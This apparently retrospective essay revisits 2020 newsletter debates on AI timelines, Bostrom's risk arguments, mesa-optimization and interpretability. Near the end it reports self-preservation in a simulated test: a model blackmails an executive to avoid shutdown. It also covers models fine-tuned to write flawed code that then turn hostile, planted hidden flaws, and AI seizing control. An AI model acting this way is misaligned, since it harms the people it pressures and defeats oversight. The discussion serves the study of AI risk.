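Shah did not find a chance below 5% very plausible. He wrote that it is almost always false to claim that neural networks are fundamentally incapable of something, because recurrent networks, which feed their own output back in, can encode any computation. A reader objected that this is not strictly true of a network with finite memory, but shared the general intuition. Shah thought the real question was whether training would find the right parameters. He granted that this could be very hard, since networks tend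 to learn the simplest way to do a task, which usually does not involve general reasoning. But training on more varied and complex tasks seemed to bring them closer to it, and GPT-3 was the latest example. To rule out human-level AI soon, Shah wanted a fairly sophisticated analysis of how much compute would be available and the minimum that would be needed.

Cotra and Finnveden attempted much of that analysis within the following year, and Bergal's opinion of Finnveden's post was more definite than anything in the talk. Bergal now had a range for model size that seemed about right, but was still as unsure as in the talk whether large models would become general enough for most jobs.

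### How the forecasts look in 2026

Cotra's median now looks much too late. Scott Alexander explains why in Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (February 2026), using a 2025 review by John Crox and data from Epoch AI. The key quantity is *effective compute*, the amount of compute multiplied by how efficiently algorithms use it. Cotra, and Tom Davidson in a later version of the model, assumed effective compute would grow 3.6 times a year. According to Epoch's figures, it grew 10.7 times a year, with compute growing about 3.6 times and algorithmic efficiency about 3 times. With these figures, Davidson's model gives 2030 instead of 2043.

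Most of the error was in the estimate of algorithmic progress. Cotra started from a study of image classifiers, which found that the compute needed for a fixed score halved every 16 months. Cotra lengthened this to two to three years, expecting researchers to optimize a transformative task less directly. Later research found that algorithms improve much faster on hard tasks than on easy ones like image classification. Cotra had warned that algorithmic progress was the least researched of the model's four main parts. The brain-based estimate, which Carlsmith's work supports, has done better. Alexander thinks it matches how far AI has come and how far it still seems to have to go, though that could be good luck.

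Epoch's rates also allow a rough check of Finnveden's extrapolation. From 2020 to 2026, they multiply compute by about 2,000 and effective compute by about 1.5 million, which is slightly above the range in which Finnveden expected near-best scores. Developers have largely stopped using the GPT-3 paper's benchmarks to compare their best models, because most scores are too close to the maximum to tell the models apart. This is not a clean test, since developers now also train their models in ways that GPT-3's did not. The predicted price of $1 billion to $10 billion is also within reach. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on compute and infrastructure from July to September 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

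Researchers now often measure AI progress by how long a task would take a person, which is closer to the link with real jobs that Bergal asked for. Understanding AI, citing the evaluation group METR, reports that GPT-2 could complete programming tasks that take people about two seconds, and GPT-5 could complete tasks that take about three hours. The best models have since become able to complete tasks that take about a day. Such tasks are well beyond the routine code on Finnveden's list, but a model that can finish them may still fail at other parts of a programmer's job.

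Bergal correctly argued in the talk that spending could not keep to its trend. Even at its late-2026 rate, Anthropic would spend about $40 billion a year on all its compute, a fifth of what the trend implied for 2022. But AI progress did not slow down the way the argument suggested. Shah's summary named only cheaper hardware as something that might make up for slower spending, but in practice better algorithms did much to make up for it.

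Astral Codex Ten puts the current range of forecasts for human-level AI at the late 2020s to the 2040s. The AI Futures Project, which wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, has guessed that AI will seriously begin to improve itself once it can handle tasks that take people a few weeks to a few months. According to Understanding AI, the length of tasks AI can handle doubles every six or seven months. At that rate, going from one working day to a month of work would take a little over two years. Forecasts later than the 2040s now come mostly from people who expect current methods to fail, an argument that Bergal did not evaluate in 2020.

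## Summaries of arguments about AI risk and alignment research

In 2020, Bergal covered four works on the danger that human-level AI could pose and what researchers could do about it: an interview with Ben Garfinkel, then at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute; Wentworth's *Demons in Imperfect Search*; DaemonicSigil's simulation of Wentworth's idea; and Daniel Filan's essay on inspecting AI systems before deployment.

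### The classic argument and Garfinkel's objections

Garfinkel gave the interview to 80,000 Hours, an organisation that gives career advice. Lempel, Wiblin and Harris (2020) published the 158-minute interview as *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments*. Bergal summarised it in AN #108, which Shah titled "Why we should scrutinize arguments for AI risk".

Garfinkel concentrated on the case that the philosopher Nick Bostrom made in the book *Superintelligence* (2014), because it was influential and relatively fleshed out. In outline, the case is:

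- AI could go from modest abilities to far beyond human ones in a short time, which would leave people little chance to correct mistakes.
- High intelligence is compatible with almost any final goal, so a very capable system need not want anything that people value. Bostrom calls this the *orthogonality thesis*.
- Almost any final goal gives a system reasons to acquire resources, keep running and stop people from changing its goal. This is *instrumental convergence*.
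- Unless developers get the goal of the first such system very nearly right, it will therefore probably take control from people and keep it.

Garfinkel thought a sudden jump to extremely powerful systems was unlikely. If abilities grow gradually, weaker systems should fail in smaller ways first, and people have a much better chance of fixing problems as they come up. The smooth scaling laws that Bergal covered later that year are consistent with gradual growth, to the extent that loss indicates ability. However, gradual progress can still be too fast for people to react.

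He also expected developers to make systems capable and give them the right goals as part of the same process. The orthogonality thesis is about which minds are possible, but developers do not pick a mind at random. A company that trains a household robot has to teach it to leave the furniture intact, because nobody would consider a robot good at cleaning if it cleared a room by throwing everything out. This argument is weak because it only covers faults that developers notice during training.

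Garfinkel responded similarly to the claim that most goals lead to harmful behaviour. He argued that engineers are not necessarily likely to build a destructive system, even if there are many ways to build one. Most arrangements of steel and concrete would not hold up traffic, but engineers still build bridges that do. He thought people were unlikely to accidentally create something destructive enough to end humanity. In *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* (2024), Alex Turner made a related objection to arguments that infer deceptive AI from the number of possible deceptive systems. He argued that counting possible systems gives little information unless one also knows which of them training tends to produce.

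Garfinkel still thought that members of the effective altruism movement should spend time working out the newer arguments for AI risk, but that those without a comparative advantage in AI should not necessarily switch to it. He was also unsure how much anyone could do in advance about a technology's long-term effects, since it is hard to see what people could have done about agriculture or industrialization that would still matter today. Even so, he called it a "moral outrage" that the world had spent less on AI safety and governance than on the 2017 animated film *The Boss Baby*. These views are consistent, because even a fairly small risk could justify more work when so few people were working on it.

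### What defenders replied

Søren Elverlin replied to Ben Garfinkel in 80 minutes of video for the AISafety.com Reading Group, introduced in *A long reply to Ben Garfinkel on scrutinizing classic AI* (2020). Elverlin mainly objected that several of the arguments Garfinkel criticized do not appear in *Superintelligence* or in *The AI Foom Debate*, an earlier exchange about sudden AI progress. Howie Lempel, who had interviewed Garfinkel, pointed to written versions of some of Garfinkel's arguments. Elverlin had seen them but set them aside early on, and he promised to read them carefully.

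Elverlin also suggested that Lempel could have pushed harder on what would happen if narrow AI systems became very good at programming AI. Lempel had asked about this, but Garfinkel replied more broadly about doing science. Lempel agreed that a follow-up would have been useful. The question matters because AI that speeds up AI research is one of the main ways gradual progress could become fast.

Another commenter thought the classic arguments were overextended rather than wrong. On this view, rapid progress, orthogonality and instrumental convergence are good reasons to think AI might be dangerous, but people read them too literally. Newer arguments add premises and evidence to the same ideas, which should raise confidence in the basic concern. This is a fair reading of the history, but it concedes most of what Garfinkel said about Bostrom's version, because the case for AI risk then depends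 heavily on the added premises.

Shah agreed "pretty strongly" with Garfinkel, but thought some of the objections came from a different frame. Garfinkel often generalized from current machine learning to future systems. Shah thought the classic arguments ignored current machine learning and rested on the claim that anything superintelligent must pursue goals and therefore have the usual instrumental subgoals. A defender of these arguments would say that if today's methods do not produce goal-directed systems, they will not produce superintelligence either. Shah was not particularly convinced by this intuition but could see its appeal.

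Later writers have tried to make the missing steps explicit. In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, Grace (2022) reconstructed the case from conversations and reading before listing its gaps. Her first premise is that any given superhuman system is likely to be goal-directed, partly because such behaviour is economically valuable and partly because training may produce it unintentionally. In *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI*, Dung starts from the premise that developers could in practice build AI capable of disempowering humanity by 2100. He adds that competition and poor coordination would lead someone to build it, and that making it safe appears to be a hard technical problem. Garfinkel's objection to a sudden jump applies less here, because none of these premises requires one.

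The dispute over which argument to answer has continued. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) complain that the AI safety community has no standard argument or single text for critics to engage with. This is close to Elverlin's problem, seen from the other side. Critics are told that the case has changed if they answer a famous book, or that the argument isn't in the book if they answer what people say in conversation.

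### Bergal's prior

Bergal praised the "really impressive breadth" of the interview and largely agreed with its criticisms of Bostrom. Bergal wrote that such criticism shows people where they are wrong and steers them towards more plausible risk scenarios.

Bergal recognized much of Garfinkel's reasoning from interviews with other researchers for AI Impacts. Alignment Newsletter #94 covers Bergal's post on what those interviews had in common. The optimists often expected AI to develop gradually and people to fix problems as they found them, but many of their arguments did not rest on a detailed technical picture. Their agreement with Garfinkel is therefore weaker support than it might seem.

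One of Bergal's main disagreements with Garfinkel was about what to assume about AI risk without a solid argument. Bergal was comfortable with a prior (a probability assigned before looking at the detailed case) that gave AI a "non-trivial chance" of being an existential threat, partly because, in Bergal's view, AI fits the category of "new intelligent species" as well as "new technology".

A reader of the draft on the EA Forum asked which species Bergal had in mind, since orangutans, octopuses and New Caledonian crows are intelligent but pose no danger to people. If only species as intelligent as humans count, there are hardly any examples. Bergal accepted the correction and changed the category to new species more intelligent than us. Humans had driven less intelligent species to extinction, whereas no technology had yet done anything comparable, so someone who thinks of AI only as a technology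 might consider an existential disaster extremely implausible.

The comparison can support a modest claim like Bergal's, but not much more. It relies almost entirely on one species, and the animals that humans wiped out had no part in designing humans, whereas AI developers choose the training data, test the results and can withdraw a system that behaves badly. There is also a selection effect, in which some dangers become prominent among people's worries simply because they are hard to analyse. If people give each of ten poorly understood dangers a 10% chance of being real, careful study would rule out about nine of them, but any that nobody can study properly will stay at 10%.

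A similar dispute followed Richard Chappell's *The basic argument for AI safety* (2026), which argued that reasonable uncertainty should allow at least a 1% chance of superintelligence within five years. A critic preferred to start by spreading the probability over all the decades in which it might arrive, which makes the chance for any one decade very small. Both starting points are somewhat arbitrary, and direct evidence on the pace of progress should soon outweigh both. For Bergal's question, the equivalent evidence is how trained systems behave.

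### Goals that nobody chose

The argument Bergal found strongest in 2020 was about *mesa-optimization*. Training a network is a search for parameter settings that score well. This search could find a network that itself searches for ways to reach a goal, and that goal might differ from the one the developers were training for. Evolution is a precedent, since it selected humans for passing on their genes and humans now pursue many other things.

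Garfinkel did not think anyone had made this case in enough detail. He also suggested that systems might learn the wrong goals because they are too unsophisticated to represent the right ones, in which case more training could help. When the same reader asked where to find a full version of the argument, Bergal replied, "Oh man, I wish". Bergal hoped someone would write a crisper case and that more powerful systems might provide early demonstrations.

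Bergal pointed to Wentworth's *Demons in Imperfect Search*, one of the two works from AN #90. Wentworth compares a training process that reduces loss step by step to a ball rolling down a hilly landscape. The ball responds only to the slope where it is, so a steep drop a little to one side doesn't affect its path. Small ridges deflect it, and the ridges that steer it towards more of the same kind influence its path the most. Eventually the ball may get stuck in a winding channel with high walls, going down much more slowly than it could. Wentworth calls such a self-reinforcing pattern a demon. His real-world examples include the chemical reactions that led to life, genes that spread at the expense of the organism, and managers in companies.

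In *Tessellating Hills*, DaemonicSigil ran gradient descent, the standard method for training neural networks, on an artificial loss landscape. Moving along one main direction always lowered the loss, and the other directions contained valleys that became steeper further out. At first the search made steady progress along the main direction and wandered in the others. Then a combination of valleys began to reinforce itself, pulled the search sideways and eventually trapped it.

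Bergal liked both posts and explained how demons differ from mesa-optimization. A mesa-optimizer appears because searching for solutions is a good way to do the task, while a demon appears because of a self-reinforcing flaw in the training process. A demon could therefore arise even on a narrow task where a network gains nothing by searching. Bergal also noted that the simulated landscape needed a fairly specific shape, so the simulation shows that demons are possible, but not how often real training produces them. In the later exchange about Garfinkel, Bergal concluded only that people do not understand powerful search processes well enough to be sure of ending up somewhere they want. Bergal also worried about the balance of power in a world with many extremely powerful AI systems, even if they all had the right goals.

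Some of the demonstrations Bergal hoped for have since appeared, though they show bad behaviour more than its inner cause. In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Anthropic placed 16 models from several developers in simulated companies. In one scenario, a model with access to company email learned that an executive was about to shut it down and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 tried to blackmail the executive in 96% of runs. Also in 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o to write code with hidden security flaws, and it then gave harmful or hostile answers to about a fifth of the unrelated questions they asked it.

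The blackmail fits instrumental convergence, since a model that is shut down cannot pursue its task, although Anthropic had designed the scenario to leave few other options, and a model might behave this way because it was trained on many stories about threatened machines. The fine-tuning result counts somewhat against Garfinkel's view that abilities and goals improve together, because a little extra training changed how the model behaved without making it more capable. But researchers found both problems in tests of systems too weak to cause a catastrophe, which is roughly how Garfinkel expected problems to be discovered.

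### Filan's case for looking inside

Bergal summarized Filan's essay *An Analytic Perspective on AI Alignment* (2020) for the newsletter. Filan proposed inspecting AI systems themselves, because tests can miss a bad goal if a system acts on it only in situations the testers did not think of.

Filan assumed that powerful AI would resemble today's neural networks and that developers would deploy it in conditions they could not fully predict. In that case, it might be enough to detect before deployment whether a system would cause bad outcomes. This would take two kinds of research. Transparency research would give developers a mechanistic understanding of a network, meaning an account of the steps by which it turns inputs into outputs. Foundational research would then let them reason about whether a system that works this way is safe.

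The plan can fail in several ways. The network may be too complicated to understand, or the theory may not cover what researchers find in it. A company may deploy a system it does not understand because a competitor is about to release its own. Developers who keep retraining a system until it passes inspection may end up with one whose faults the inspection cannot find.

In the opinion accompanying Bergal's summary, Shah supported more work on analysing networks but doubted that it would reduce risk in this way. He expected mechanistic understanding to get harder at least in proportion to a model's complexity, and probably faster. Some members of OpenAI's Clarity team had spent several years on a single image classifier, so understanding it took far more resources than training it. Shah allowed that it might be better not to deploy powerful AI until someone understood it mechanistically,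 but thought this too strong a property to aim for in practice. Filan agreed that it was an open question whether such understanding was possible, but replied that there was not yet much evidence that it wasn't.

The cost comparison is a good argument against doing the analysis by hand, but it is weaker if software can do most of the work. Networks also may not get steadily harder to understand as they become more capable. According to Evan Hubinger's *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (2019), Olah, who led the Clarity team, guessed that networks more capable than very simple models are harder to understand at first, then become easier as they learn concepts that people share. Beyond human ability, they may become harder again as their concepts become alien. If Olah is right, inspection could work well for systems around human level but fail for the more capable systems that worry people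 most.

Other critics doubt that understanding networks is the best use of researchers' time. In *Against almost every theory of impact of interpretability* (2023), Charbel-Raphaël Segerie argues that there are other ways to guard against deceptive AI and lists several neglected ones. A commenter objected that Segerie mostly asserts the value of these alternatives without showing it.

Evidence from 2025 supports a weaker version of Filan's plan. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, describes an exercise in which one team gave a model a hidden flaw and other teams tried to find it. Several succeeded, some using tools for looking inside the model. Amodei's goal was for such tools to reliably detect most problems by 2027.

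But finding a planted flaw is much easier than establishing that a system has no dangerous ones. When Anthropic's researchers traced the internal steps of Claude 3.5 Haiku in 2025, they got a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Late that year, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it was moving away from trying to reverse-engineer networks completely and towards problems where partial understanding would be useful. So Shah's doubt about complete understanding has held up so far, and inspection has become one of several useful checks.
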